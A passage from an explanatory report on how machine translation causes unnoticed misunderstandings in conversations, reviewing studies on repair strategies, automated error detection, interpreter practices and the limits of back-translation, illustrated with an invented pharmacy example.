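Speakers can miss errors because translation quality can differ between the two directions. English speakers were confused more often than their Igbo, Farsi and Spanish partners, but Tagalog speakers marked more of the messages they received as confusing than their English-speaking partners did. Some participants who received the better translations were puzzled when their partner asked for clarification, because everything had been clear to them. People's standards also differ. Igbo and Farsi speakers tolerated more errors after poor experiences with machine translation in their languages.

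If a translation app turns a pharmacist's English into good Spanish but a customer's Spanish into poor English, the customer will think the app works well. The pharmacist may decide that the customer is confused about her own prescription.

### How many misunderstandings go unnoticed

*Corpus of Cross-lingual Dialogues with Minutes and Detection of Misunderstandings* (Čechovič, Komorníková and colleagues, 2025) gives the best available count, drawn from a collection called InCroMin of recorded online meetings in which people spoke their own languages and read translations of each other on screen. The software used Whisper to turn speech into English text, then a small version of NLLB-200 to translate that text into the reader's language. Apart from two simulated interviews with refugees in the wider collection, the conversations were real. Many of the volunteers could have spoken English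 to each other but agreed not to.

Two annotators then looked for misunderstandings in 14 two-person meetings. For each misunderstanding, they noted a probable cause and whether the speakers seemed to notice, for example by repeating something or asking a question soon afterwards. They marked 222 misunderstandings and saw no sign that the speakers had noticed 43% of them.

On average, an annotator found about nine misunderstandings in a meeting of roughly half an hour, and about four of them passed without a reaction. The total of 222 comes from 25 readings of 14 meetings, because both annotators read 11 of the meetings and only one read the other three. An incident that both marked counts twice, so dividing 222 by 14 does not give the number of misunderstandings per meeting. The annotators agreed closely on how many unnoticed misunderstandings each meeting contained, but Čechovič and colleagues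 did not check whether both had marked the same ones.

The annotators attributed 36.5% of these misunderstandings to errors in recognition or translation, 19.4% to technical failures such as a lost connection, and 14.4% to delay, as when someone replied to an old sentence because the latest one had not appeared yet. The remaining 29.7% could have happened in a single language. Čechovič and colleagues do not report how often speakers noticed each kind, so anywhere from none to all of the 81 recognition or translation errors could have gone unnoticed. If speakers missed these errors as often as the other kinds, about 35 of the 222 misunderstandings were unnoticed recognition or translation errors, or between one and two per reading.

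The annotators may also have missed the most dangerous cases. Because they did not know most of the languages, they read English translations that people had corrected after the meetings. In a corrected text, the cashew exchange would be a question about allergies followed by the answer "I can handle them", and nothing would look wrong. The method works best when a misunderstanding leads to a reply that doesn't fit, so the true number of unnoticed translation errors could well be higher than these figures.

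Shared knowledge seems to help people notice misunderstandings. In meetings with a Czech speaker, the annotators saw no reaction to 36% of misunderstandings, compared with 53% in the other meetings. Many of the Czech meetings were between a professor and his students, who already knew a lot about what the other was likely to say. A pharmacist and a new customer have less shared knowledge to help them notice errors.

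The system may also have given false reassurance in other ways. Some participants reported that it produced short affirmative sentences in response to any sound, so a cough could reach the other person as a "yes". Others said that questions turned into statements, or that a mistranslated remark about who should speak first seemed to introduce a new topic. In just over half of the 45 questionnaires they returned, participants still judged the tool usable as it was, though many of them found it tedious.

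### A language model that looks for misunderstandings

Software that follows both sides of a conversation might detect misunderstandings that the speakers miss. Čechovič and colleagues gave the meeting texts to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model that newer ones have long since surpassed, and asked it to find the misunderstandings. The annotators then judged its findings. The paper reports that Gemini found 77% of the misunderstandings (recall) and that 47% of its findings were correct (precision).

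The paper's results table gives these two figures the other way round. It lists 122 misunderstandings that Gemini found, 137 that it missed and 36 false findings, which makes the precision 122 ÷ 158, or 77%, and the recall 122 ÷ 259, or 47%. (The table contains 259 misunderstandings instead of 222, perhaps because the annotators accepted some that only Gemini had found.) Anyone who wants to build an alarm needs to know which version is right. The figures below are averages per reading of a meeting. The first column applies the stated rates to the 222 misunderstandings, and the second divides the counts in the paper's table by the 25 readings.

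| Per half-hour meeting | Rates stated in the text | Counts in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 14.5 | 6.3 |
| Correct alerts | 6.8 | 4.9 |
| False alerts | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| Missed misunderstandings | 2.0 | 5.5 |

If the stated rates are right, an alert would interrupt the meeting about every two minutes, and more than half of the alerts would be false. People would probably learn to ignore them. If the table's counts are right, an alert would come about every five minutes and would usually be correct, but the system would miss more than half of the misunderstandings, and people might assume they had understood each other whenever there was no alert.

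The table is more likely to be correct. Čechovič and colleagues say that Gemini often reported one misunderstanding in a long passage where the annotators had marked several, which would lower its recall. In five meetings they mention, one annotator rejected four of Gemini's findings and the other rejected none. Those counts fit an average of 1.4 false alerts much better than an average of 7.7.

Neither version shows how the system would perform live. Gemini read the whole conversation in corrected English after it had ended, whereas an alarm would have to work from raw machine output while people were still talking. The researchers' instructions also gave two examples of what to look for: a speaker checking whether the other had understood, and a reply on a completely different topic. In the first case, at least one speaker already suspects a problem. The paper does not report how many of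 the unnoticed misunderstandings Gemini found, and people need an alarm most for those. A newer model with access to the original speech and the translation could compare the two directly, which this test did not try.

### Blaming the other person

People do notice some errors but blame them on the wrong source. In the chats that Robertson and Díaz studied, participants described translated messages as "abrupt", "demanding" and "flirtatious", and struggled to separate their opinion of the translation from their opinion of the person.

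People assigned blame according to what the error looked like. One English speaker playing a landlord saw a few Igbo words left in a message and assumed, correctly, that the translator had failed to translate them. Later the tenant asked politely when someone could come to fix the ceiling, and the translation read "Please hurry up and get someone to fix the ceiling." Nothing about the sentence suggested a machine error because it was good English, and the landlord was surprised that a tenant would put it like that.

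Misplaced blame can also spoil an attempt to fix a misunderstanding. In another chat, a simple clarifying question was translated so badly that the Igbo speaker thought his partner was tired of him and wanted him to go away. And people adapt to a tone their partner never used. One Spanish speaker wrote more formally because the incoming messages sounded formal, then learned in the interview that the partner had been chatting as if to a friend.

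Lim, Cosley and Fussell (2022), in *Understanding Cross-lingual Pragmatic Misunderstandings in Email Communication*, measured how this harms the sender. They collected 90 emails making everyday requests, such as asking a boss for a week off, and 225 people in the United States who spoke only English each read six. The emails came in equal numbers from native English speakers, Chinese speakers writing in English, and Chinese speakers writing in Chinese, whose emails the researchers put through Microsoft's Bing translator. The writers had rated how polite they meant to be, so the researchers could compare this with how polite they sounded to readers. The figures in the table are average ratings from 1 to 7, except for the grammar errors.

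| | Native speakers | Chinese speakers writing in English | Machine-translated from Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors per email | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Clarity | 5.93 | 5.69 | 4.48 |
| Appropriateness | 5.30 | 4.92 | 4.07 |
| Liking for the sender | 4.86 | 4.60 | 4.10 |
| Likelihood of agreeing to the request | 5.43 | 5.29 | 4.66 |

The machine-translated emails were about as grammatical as the native speakers', but readers liked their senders least and were least willing to do what they asked. Readers also rated these emails 0.59 points less polite than the writers had intended. There was almost no such gap for the emails that Chinese speakers had written in English, even though these had nearly twice as many grammar errors.

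The machine causes only part of this. Readers found the translated emails less clear, and unclear emails tended to get lower ratings on everything else. Politeness also varies between languages. Lim and colleagues mention a friendly Chinese invitation that means, word for word, "Come and eat with us, or I will get mad at you!" Even an accurate translation would sound rude in English. Someone writing in Chinese leaves it to the translator to adjust the message for an English reader, which someone writing in English can do directly.

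Readers judged machine-translated emails less harshly when they learned that the sender was not a native English speaker and saw a Chinese name on the email. The politeness gap for these emails was 1.05 points without this information and 0.26 with it. Readers who were given it also liked the senders more and were more willing to agree to their requests, although machine-translated emails still scored lowest. Also telling readers that a machine had translated the email made no further difference. Lim and colleagues suggest that readers who knew the sender's background may already have suspected machine translation.

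An older experiment seems to contradict this. In *How Beliefs about the Presence of Machine Translation Impact Multilingual Collaborations*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2014) paired 32 native English speakers with native Mandarin speakers to draw a route on a map together over text chat. They told half of the English speakers that their partner was using machine translation and the other half that their partner was writing in English. This was true for only some people in each group.

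People who believed that a machine was translating blamed their partner less for misunderstandings (1.28 versus 1.64 on a scale from 1 to 7) and had a better impression of them (5.21 versus 4.42). Both effects appeared whether or not a machine was really translating. Blame ratings were close to the bottom of the scale in both groups, so few people openly blamed their partner. They mostly blamed the task. The difference in impression was larger, which suggests that people may think less of a partner without consciously holding the errors against them.

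The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Everyone in the map experiment knew that their partner was a native Mandarin speaker, so the effect of believing that a machine was translating is comparable to what Lim and colleagues tested. But Lim and colleagues' labels were always true, so the right comparison is with the people in the map experiment who really were receiving machine translations. Among them, the belief made no difference to willingness to work with the partner again (4.02 against 4.00). It made a difference only when the partner was actually writing in English (4.97 against 3.27), probably because the messages were better than people expected from a machine. The studies still disagree about people's impressions of their partner, but on that question Gao and colleagues had only 32 people and the far clumsier translation software of the time.

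So telling readers that an email comes from someone who speaks another language probably helps, while a label saying a machine translated it may add little. Lim and colleagues warn that revealing a sender's background can also lead to discrimination, and cite field experiments in which applicants with foreign-sounding names got fewer replies from employers. In a conversation across a counter, both people already know they speak different languages and that a machine is translating. The landlord in the Igbo chat also knew this, but still took "Please hurry up" for the tenant's own words.

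## How people repair a conversation through a translating machine

Suppose the customer in the pharmacy does notice that something is wrong. The machine has transcribed "tablets" as "cabinets" and produced a Spanish sentence about not taking these cabinets with milk. Without a machine, the repair would take four steps and a few seconds. The customer notices the trouble and asks "These what?", the pharmacist says "tablets", and the customer repeats the word to show that she has understood. Here, the question, the answer and the repeated word must all pass through the system that made the error.

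At the error rates invented earlier for the pharmacy, 7.8% of turns arrive altered, so all three turns of the repair would arrive intact about 78% of the time (0.922³). The real figure is probably lower, because all three turns concern the word the machine already got wrong.

### Asking what the other person meant

People usually ask for clarification in very few words and rely on intonation, which gives a translator little information. In Spanish, "Con leche" ("with milk") is a statement or a question depending only on the intonation.

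Hara and Iqbal (2015), in *Effect of Machine Translation in Interlingual Conversation*, studied an early prototype for live translation in video calls. Eight French–German pairs and 15 English–German pairs used it to make up stories together, with translations delivered as captions, as a synthetic voice or as both. Eight of the 46 participants complained that the system confused questions with statements, and one German speaker called this "a total block in a conversation". Participants in the InCroMin meetings reported the same fault.

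The machine can also translate a clarifying question so badly that it seems rude, as it did to the Igbo speaker who concluded that his partner was tired of him. The attempt at repair then created a second misunderstanding, which the pair could clear up only through the same translator.

In a video call or across a counter, people can communicate in ways that bypass the translator. One of Hara and Iqbal's participants showed with gestures and facial expressions that a translation made no sense. Fifteen of the 46 said it helped to hear their partner's own voice. An English speaker who knew only a few words of German could pick out "nein", "ja" and "Space Needle", and offer a guess for the partner to confirm. A guess is more useful than "I don't understand" because the speaker can tell from it which part the listener understood.

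Text chat offers none of this. Robertson and Díaz suggest two substitutes. Either person could mark a confusing message or phrase, and both would see the mark. They could also choose from stock requests, such as a request to reword something, that professionals have translated in advance. Either method would let people ask for a repair without machine translation, though the answer would still need it.

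### Ignoring, guessing and asking

Robertson and Díaz used chat transcripts and interviews to work out what participants had done about messages they found confusing. Most had not asked about them.

| Response to a confusing message | Turns |
|---|---|
| Ignored the confusing part | 60 |
| Guessed the meaning | 21 |
| Asked for clarification | 20 |
| Replied in general terms | 3 |
| Repeated something | 3 |
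| Simplified something | 2 |

People ignored the problem three times as often as they asked about it, though these counts are rough because the researchers relied heavily on what participants mentioned in the interviews.

Ignoring a problem is easier at the time than asking about it, because a question and its answer take two more turns through an unreliable translator. One participant skipped an untranslated passage because he thought it was irrelevant to the problem he was trying to solve, although he had little way of knowing that without understanding it.

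Ignoring a passage creates false agreement because a reply to part of a message looks like a reply to all of it. An English speaker paired with a Farsi speaker estimated that perhaps half the translated sentences were wrong. He managed because his partner sent several sentences at a time and he needed to understand only one or two. His partner could not tell which ones he had understood.

A guess creates false agreement in a different way, because a reply based on a wrong guess can fit as well as one based on a right guess. In one chat about childcare, a translated message said that if the parent could pay for first-aid training, the parent could take a class. The parent read "you" as "I" and assumed that the nanny would take the class, which is surely the better reading. The person who read "I have a night time" as a preference for night shifts reasoned in much the same way and was wrong.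 In both cases the conversation moved on. Listeners normally start a repair in the next turn, so with each further turn, anyone is less likely to go back and check the guess.

An older study seems to show people behaving differently. Condon and Miller, in *Can you read this well?*, analysed 506 messages from July 2002, when about 20 people tried out an instant messenger that translated between English, Spanish and Portuguese. Both worked at MITRE, the American research organisation that had built the messenger. They concluded that when people noticed a failure of understanding, they asked and answered direct questions about it. They counted 27 messages as explicit repairs, including "What does PKO mean?", though some had nothing to do with translation. In another 14 messages, the sender reworded something in the hope of a better translation, and in seven, the sender used a trick they already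 knew would work.

The two studies probably differ more in method than in what people did. Condon and Miller had only the chat logs, which don't show when someone ignored a sentence or guessed its meaning. Robertson and Díaz learned about such cases by interviewing people. Direct requests for clarification were rare in both studies. In the MITRE logs, 23 of the 506 messages (4.5%) dealt with a failure to understand a particular message, and that figure includes answers as well as questions. In the later chats, participants asked for clarification in 20 of 628 turns (3.2%).

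People in the MITRE logs seem to ask more when more depends on the answer. Role-playing exercises accounted for about a quarter of the messages but two thirds of the explicit repairs. Users also often complained about a translation without trying to correct it. Only two of 16 complaints about poor translations gave the right wording. The users were partly there to evaluate the system, so they had a reason to comment on errors they could tolerate.

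### Saying it again in other words

Once the speaker knows something went wrong, she has to say it differently. Of Hara and Iqbal's 46 participants, 29 mentioned repeating or rephrasing, and 39 said they had changed how they spoke. They slowed down, spoke up, and chose simpler words and sentences. This seems to have helped somewhat, since the French–German pairs rated the speech recognition better in the last of three rounds than in the first two. Their average rating for the success of the conversation still stayed below the midpoint of the scale.

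Some errors persisted despite these strategies. More than half of the participants said the system failed on names. One German speaker repeatedly tried to say "Ava", but the system kept transcribing it as the German word for "but". Repeating a name does not help if it is not in the recogniser's vocabulary, and a name has no simpler synonym. Recognition has improved greatly since 2015, and "Ava" would probably be recognised today, but a rare surname or the name of a new drug may still not be. Hara and Iqbal recommend letting people type such words.

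People slow down because it helps a human listener, but doing so could make the translation worse. The system treated a pause as the end of a sentence, so when a speaker separated her words, it translated fragments. Some speakers also saw from the captions that the system had misheard them but had no way to stop the synthetic voice. One French speaker started laughing because he knew his partner was about to hear an error.

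Rephrasing can also change how polite a message sounds. In one of Robertson and Díaz's chats, a client needed a building cleaned by the next day, and the Farsi-speaking cleaner did not understand. The client repeated the request several times, simplifying it each time. He said that he would normally have asked, "can you please clean the building for me", but he ended up giving orders. Even if the last version was translated accurately, it conveyed a bluntness that he had adopted only for the machine.

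He also could not see which words had failed. Participants had sensible theories about what was hard to translate, such as long sentences and idioms, but had trouble acting on them. Some used figurative language even when trying to avoid it, and the translator rendered "standing water" for a Farsi speaker with the verb for a person standing up. Others could not tell how much to simplify. An Igbo speaker wondered whether to answer "no" or "no experience", because the shorter reply might be too vague and the longer one might be mistranslated.

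Condon and Miller distinguish between rewording a message in the hope that it will translate correctly and rewording it in a way the sender knows will work. In all seven messages of the second kind, the sender wrote "i" for "I" because the translator kept failing on the capital letter. The senders had learned this by watching the translations, which the messenger displayed beside the originals. A software update could make such a trick useless.

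### Checking that the repair worked

People often complete a repair by repeating the important word, as the callers to directory enquiries did with telephone numbers. This depends on the word coming back unchanged, and a translating machine often changes it.

In *Effects of machine translation on collaborative work*, Yamashita and Ishida (2006) studied eight pairs of people from China, Korea and Japan. The pairs had to describe things so that their partner could identify them, both in English, their shared second language, and in their own languages through a translating chat system. When people talk directly, they settle on a name for each thing and then shorten it. Robertson and Díaz, summarizing the research, report that machine translation made it hard to keep to one name or refer back to something said earlier, which they trace to asymmetric and inconsistent translations.

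A translation is asymmetric when translating a word into another language and back produces a different word. In an invented example, a pharmacist asks for a customer's prescription, which the machine translates into Spanish as "receta". The customer checks by asking "¿La receta?", but "receta" also means "recipe", and the pharmacist reads "The recipe?" The pharmacist then tries to correct a misunderstanding, although the customer had understood the request.

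The opposite case is more dangerous. Suppose the pharmacist says that the drops are for the right eye, and the machine translates "right" as the Spanish word for "correct". The customer asks "The correct eye?" in Spanish. The machine translates this as "The right eye?", and the pharmacist says yes. The customer noticed the problem and the pharmacist answered honestly, but the error went uncorrected because "right" has both meanings.

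An inconsistent translation uses different words for the same thing. If "tablets" becomes "pastillas" in one sentence and "comprimidos" in the next, the customer may wonder whether she should be taking two medicines. Good human speakers avoid this by sticking to the word their partner has accepted. The pharmacist may do that in English without knowing that the Spanish word has changed.

Newer translators use more context, so they may be more consistent than those of 2006. Context helps less with a repair, because a two-word question such as "¿La receta?" contains hardly any. Repeating a number is safer than repeating an ordinary word, and pointing at the left or right eye is safer still.

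### Rating a translation or editing it

A sender who knows some of the other language can deal with a bad translation before the conversation needs repair. Xiao, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Human Agency, Attending to Its Cost*, tested two ways of doing this. They paired 45 recent Chinese immigrants to the United States with 45 native English speakers for half-hour text chats about choosing a house. Each immigrant had a description of a family's needs, and their partner had details of two houses. The immigrants wrote in Mandarin and saw the English translation.

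One version of the chat tool let them give the translation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which their partner saw with the message. A second version let them edit the English before their partner received it. A third also offered two paraphrases written by a language model. Afterwards, both people ranked five considerations, such as cost and schools, by importance to the family. The researchers scored how closely each pair's rankings matched, from 0 to 1.

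| | Rating | Editing | Editing with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants' control over their messages, rated by themselves (1–7) | 4.34 | 5.95 | 6.13 |
| The same, rated by their partners (1–7) | 5.30 | 5.73 | 5.87 |
| Topics per conversation | 6.20 | 7.93 | 9.00 |
| Immigrants' further messages per topic | 3.76 | 2.89 | 2.50 |
| Match between the two rankings (0–1) | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

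Immigrants who could edit felt much more in control of what they said, which the researchers call agency. Their partners did not notice a significant difference. Pairs in the editing groups covered more topics but in less depth, and they ended up with less similar views of what the family needed. The paraphrases added little to the sense of control. Immigrants looked at them for about 30% of their messages and used wording from them in about 20%.

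The paper states that conversations were deepest in the rating group, but its averages for whole pairs show the opposite: 4.10 further messages per topic with rating, 5.10 with editing and 6.11 with paraphrases. The separate figures for immigrants and Americans support the stated conclusion, adding up to 6.66 with rating, 5.84 with editing and 5.31 with paraphrases. The averages for pairs were therefore probably printed in reverse order.

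Xiao and colleagues think that editing English used up attention that the immigrants would otherwise have given to the conversation. That is plausible, since editing requires people to produce English, while rating only requires them to recognise whether it is good. However, participants in the editing groups did not report a heavier workload. Another possible explanation is that the American knew to be careful with a message when it had a thumbs-down, which, unlike a written apology for a bad translation, did not need translating.

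The experiment had no group that used plain translation, so we can't tell whether ratings improved understanding. They may only have done less harm than editing. The experiment also used a small open-source translator, and a better translation would need less editing. The immigrants had a medium command of English, but a customer who knows no English could not edit or rate the translation.

The results suggest that a pharmacist who knows some Spanish would do better to correct a wrong dose or a missing "not" and leave clumsy wording alone. Xiao and colleagues similarly recommend that the software encourage people to edit mainly where a serious misunderstanding is likely.

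### When the machine asks the speaker

A system can also start a repair before it translates anything. If the recogniser cannot distinguish "can" from "can't" in the pharmacist's speech, the system can ask her in English which she said. Neither the question nor her answer goes through the translator, and the customer hears only the corrected sentence.

In the early 2010s, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded work on speech translation systems that try to catch their own errors. *Active error detection and resolution for speech-to-speech translation* (Prasad, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) describes one from Raytheon BBN Technologies, an American research company. Before translating, the system checked for names and terms missing from its vocabulary, words with several meanings, words that sound alike, idioms and badly formed sentences. When it found a likely problem,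 it started a short dialogue with the user. It also ranked the types of error so that it could deal with the most important first when a sentence had several.

Speakers struggle to fix most of these errors alone. "Right" in "the right eye" has several meanings, and the name "Ava" was missing from the vocabulary. A system that detects an unknown name can ask the speaker to spell it, which is more useful than letting her repeat it five times.

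BBN's system translated between English and Iraqi Arabic. *Interactive Error Resolution Strategies for Speech-to-Speech Translation Systems* (2013) reports that, in an evaluation from English to Arabic, the system's error-resolution dialogue raised the share of error-affected concepts translated correctly by 34 percentage points. This figure covers only the concepts affected by errors, not translation as a whole. In *Error-Tolerant Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2015), Kumar, Hewavitharana and colleagues described a later version that people could use without looking at a screen. It tried to detect recognition errors and asked the speaker for help with them.

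How a system asks for confirmation affects whether people correct it. Condon and Miller cite a 1999 experiment with an automated train enquiry service, which could either ask directly, "Do you want to leave on Monday the 5th of January?", or include the date in its next question by asking what time the caller wanted to leave on the 5th. Callers were more likely to correct a wrong date if the service asked directly or told them to correct any error. Designers had preferred the indirect form because it saves a turn. In a translated consultation, a direct question such as "Did you say can't?" is probably worth the extra seconds.

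Such a system can prompt people only about possible errors that it detects. If the recogniser wrongly outputs "can" with a high confidence score, the pharmacist gets no question and has more reason than before to assume that there was no error. People who are often asked about harmless words would also learn to say yes without thinking. Their answers also pass through the recogniser, which can get a spelled-out name wrong too.

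### What interpreters do when they are unsure

Interest in the idea has revived because language models can follow a whole conversation and phrase a sensible question. Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Interpreting*, researchers at Apple, looked at the practice of human interpreters for rules that a machine could adopt. Drawing mainly on Jones's 2002 account of conference interpreting, they describe what an interpreter does when in doubt:

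1. If a minor detail is uncertain, simplify or generalise.
2. If something important is uncertain, ask the speaker, or admit the failure if asking is impossible.
3. If failures become too frequent, for example because of noise, warn the audience or refuse to continue until conditions improve.

If a translating machine in a pharmacy could not determine whether someone had said "these tablets" or "these two tablets", it could leave out the number unless the number was the dose. If it could not determine whether someone had said "can't", it would ask the speaker. If a coffee grinder kept drowning out the pharmacist, it would tell both people to move.

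According to *Bridging the Usability Gap* (Fantinuoli, 2026), current systems usually do none of this. They deliver the most probable version in fluent language, without telling the listener that it may be wrong. Fantinuoli proposes that a system should weigh the risk of an error against the harm from a delay, then choose whether to go ahead, hedge, leave something out or ask.

Fantinuoli illustrates this with instructions for a language model. If the recogniser's confidence is below 0.75, or the predicted translation quality is below 0.6, the model should prefer a cautious paraphrase with a hedge such as "approximately", or omit the doubtful words. He presents the thresholds as examples that would need testing. A more basic problem is that the listener will think the hedge came from the speaker. If a doctor says 80 and the patient hears "approximately 80", the patient will conclude that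 the figure need not be exact. Omission can be just as misleading, as when "with milk" disappears from the pharmacist's warning.

Human interpreters can avoid this confusion by making clear that the doubt is theirs, as in an example from Sperber and colleagues: "Speaker may have said 'revenue'." A machine could do the same with a message on the screen, a distinct sound or a different voice.

### Translating literally, smoothing over or asking

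Everyone in this debate agrees that a machine should translate the meaning of an idiom rather than its individual words. Fantinuoli's example is an Italian way of wishing someone luck that mentions a wolf, which an English listener should hear as "Good luck". People disagree about what the machine should do when a speaker misspeaks, sounds rude or says something that makes no sense.

One approach is to translate what the person said, mistakes included. Suppose a pharmacist says 50 milligrams when she means 5. A machine that silently changes the figure may prevent an overdose, but the pharmacist never learns of her slip and may write 50 on the label. If she did mean 50, the machine has changed the dose without anyone knowing. Faithful translation leaves the decision to the person responsible for it. It also preserves evidence, such as the confused speech a doctor needs to hear when judging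 whether a patient is confused. Sperber and colleagues accept part of this argument, saying that interpreters must translate deliberate rudeness, dishonesty and bad reasoning unchanged.

Robertson and Díaz also argue that developers have tried to make translated chat feel like a chat in one language, which may help people forget that a machine is involved. Visible flaws in the output at least remind people where to look when something sounds wrong.

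Good interpreters correct some mistakes without saying so. If a speaker says "million" when the context shows that she means "billion", an interpreter may just say "billion". According to the reasoning that Sperber and colleagues report, listeners who hear the wrong figure may blame the interpreter and stop trusting the rest. Correcting the slip also spares the speaker embarrassment and saves time. For Fantinuoli, being faithful means saying what the speaker would have said if she had been fluent in the other language. Translating a slip as spoken can badly mislead listeners, as in the Warsaw lecture, where the service translated the speaker's false start and the audience heard that America was sorry.

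But silent correction depends on knowing what the speaker meant. Interpreters disagree about how readily to correct a speaker, even though they can usually see the room and know why people are there. Sperber and colleagues also wonder whether users would accept a machine's corrections at all, or only if the screen showed them. Fantinuoli favours adapting a message to its audience, but wants systems to avoid softening or sharpening sensitive language unless the context demands it, and to intervene as little as possible when the stakes are high.

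Asking the speaker can supply information that the machine lacks. A pharmacist knows whether she meant 5 or 50, which the machine can't reliably work out from context. BBN's evaluation suggests that asking can correct many concepts that the machine gets wrong. The MITRE logs suggest that people tolerate a good deal of talk about the conversation itself when they have a reason to get it right.

Questions from the machine interrupt the conversation and add delay, and 20 of the 46 participants in Hara and Iqbal's calls already complained about delays. In simultaneous interpreting, where the translation runs alongside the speech, there is usually no chance to ask. At a lecture, the system may therefore only be able to show an on-screen note that a figure is uncertain.

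Both papers are proposals and do not test these choices on users, so for now any rule has to be based on how much harm a wrong decision would do. Leaving out a false start is unlikely to do much harm. For doses, negations, names and dates, a pharmacy system should ask the pharmacist whenever it is uncertain, because she is there and can answer right away. If it changes anything else she said, it should show her the change in English so that she can object.

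## Back-translation and other checks in the sender's own language

Back-translation lets a sender check a translation into a language she can't read. A machine translates her message, the same machine or another one translates the output back into her language, and she compares the result with what she meant. If a pharmacist who reads no Spanish says "You can't take these tablets with milk" to a Spanish-speaking customer and then reads "You can take these tablets with milk" on her screen, she knows to try again before the customer leaves.

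The pharmacist should compare the back-translation with what she remembers saying, not with the transcript. If the recogniser wrote "can" for "can't", the transcript and the back-translation will match, and both will be wrong. Back-translation also starts from the Spanish text, so it will not reveal that the synthetic voice mispronounced a drug name. It helps only the sender, because the customer would have to read English to compare the pharmacist's sentence with its back-translation.

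### How a back-translation can mislead

Back-translation can hide an error in the translation, which falsely reassures the sender. It can also introduce a new error, which causes a false alarm. The table gives an invented example of each.

| | False reassurance | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Take once a day | Do you have a cold? |
| Output | Tome once al día | ¿Está constipada? |
| What the customer understands | Take eleven a day | Do you have a cold? |
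| Back-translation | Take once a day | Are you constipated? |
| What the pharmacist concludes | The Spanish is right | The Spanish is wrong |

In the first example, the machine leaves the English word "once" untranslated, and in Spanish "once" means eleven. When the machine translates the message back into English, it leaves the word alone again, so the pharmacist reads exactly what she typed. Idioms can go wrong in a similar way. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a project on finding discrepancies in farm machinery manuals, cites early work in which a bad translation of "tit for tat" was back-translated to the exact original, presumably because translating each word literally in both directions restores the original words.

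The return system can also hide an error by turning a strange sentence into a more plausible one. "Take eleven a day" is an unlikely instruction, so a system that favours likely sentences may produce "once" even if it recognises the Spanish number. An ambiguous word can hide an error without this kind of correction, as with the eye drops, where the Spanish for "the correct eye" can come back as "the right eye".

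In the second example, the output is normal Spanish in Spain, but "constipada" looks like "constipated" and has that meaning in some other countries. The pharmacist now tries to fix a good sentence and may make it worse. *SemMT* (2020), which presents a method for testing translation software, notes that a round trip tests two translations at once, so it is unclear which one failed. It also notes that Chinese and Japanese nouns have the same form in the singular and the plural. A correct Chinese sentence about "tablets" may therefore come back as "tablet".

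Harmless rewording causes false alarms too, especially when software compares the texts. *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (2020) explains that BLEU, a score based on shared word sequences, penalises a paraphrase as if it were an error. Methods that compare meaning did better and depended less on which system did the back-translation. People compare meaning without being told to, but still have to decide whether each difference matters.

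*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) used back-translation to rank 3,000 English translations from ancient Buddhist texts in Pali by how badly the original wording survived the round trip. The worst-ranked 600 included about two thirds of the translations that a panel had judged to contain major errors (139 of roughly 207), but more than three quarters of the 600 had no major error. A simpler score that needed no back-translation found 147 of the translations with major errors. The researchers had enriched the sample, presumably with likely errors, so ordinary text would probably produce more false alarms for every real error.

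### Using a different system for the return trip

Many people back-translate by copying the output into the same app and reversing the direction. Researchers sometimes do the same. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of how well language models translate, has each model translate a sentence from English into another language and back. This measures the two translations together, so a model could get full marks by making a mistake in the first and undoing it in the second.

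A different system helps when the first one repeatedly makes an error that the second does not. A system that recognised "once" as a Spanish number would return "Take eleven a day", and the pharmacist would see the problem immediately. A different system does not help with "the correct eye", because any competent system might reasonably return "right". A better return system can hide more errors because it is better at guessing what a garbled sentence should have said, while a weaker one guesses less well and raises more false alarms.

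If the pharmacist asks a chatbot to translate a sentence and then to translate it back in the same conversation, the chatbot can simply repeat the original English. *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people find out whether they are talking to an AI, avoided this by requesting back-translations separately, without giving the model the original. Using a different model for the back-translation is a further precaution. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026), which covers eight languages, checks whether its back-translation results hold when the model is changed in this way.

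### More confidence, but hardly better messages

Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021), in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, tested whether back-translation helps people write messages that translate well. They showed 52 English speakers screenshots of web forms that already contained a message, such as a special request to a hotel. The participants had to write each message in English that a machine could translate into Czech or Estonian, which they did not know. The screen also showed varying combinations of a back-translation, suggested paraphrases, and red highlighting on English words that had probably caused a translation error.

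Participants completed 2,486 messages and rated their confidence in each translation from 1 to 5. Native speakers of Czech and Estonian then rated the quality of the translations. Participants were 0.6 points more confident when they saw a back-translation, but their translations were not significantly better. When back-translation was the only aid, confidence averaged 4.15 and quality 4.24. Confidence was much lower with highlighting alone, at 2.84, although quality was nearly as high at 4.13. Across all messages, the correlation between confidence and quality was 0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

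The quality ratings don't show that rewording a message to make it easier to translate could also slightly change its meaning. In about a third of cases, the participant had written a complete earlier version of the message, so the researchers could compare it with the final one. When people had only a back-translation to help them, the Czech or Estonian translation matched their English 0.33 points better after rewording, but their English matched the message on the form 0.24 points less well.

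Some rewordings worked well. One participant wrote that they were teaching their son English, and the Czech translation used the word for "Englishman". Changing "English" to "English language" fixed it. Another participant changed "my ID has expired" to "my ID is out of date", but the Czech then implied that the card had become obsolete.

Most of the translations were good to begin with, averaging 4.19 out of 5, so there was little room for improvement and much of the extra confidence was justified. The experiment also did not ask people to reject bad translations, which someone about to hand over medical instructions needs to be able to do.

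### Doctors deciding what to give a patient

In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) asked 65 doctors in the United States who knew no Chinese to make that decision. The study used Google Translate's Chinese translations of 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions, which tell patients what to do after they go home. For each sentence, the doctors said whether they would give the translation to a patient who read only Chinese, and how confident they were.

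They first judged all the sentences without help. Then 35 of them judged the same sentences again with back-translations from Google Translate. The other 30 instead saw labels from quality estimation, software that predicts how good a translation is without comparing it with a correct version. The software labelled each translation as consistent with the source, keeping most of its meaning or keeping only some of it. Three bilingual doctors had already decided which translations were accurate and how dangerous the errors were.

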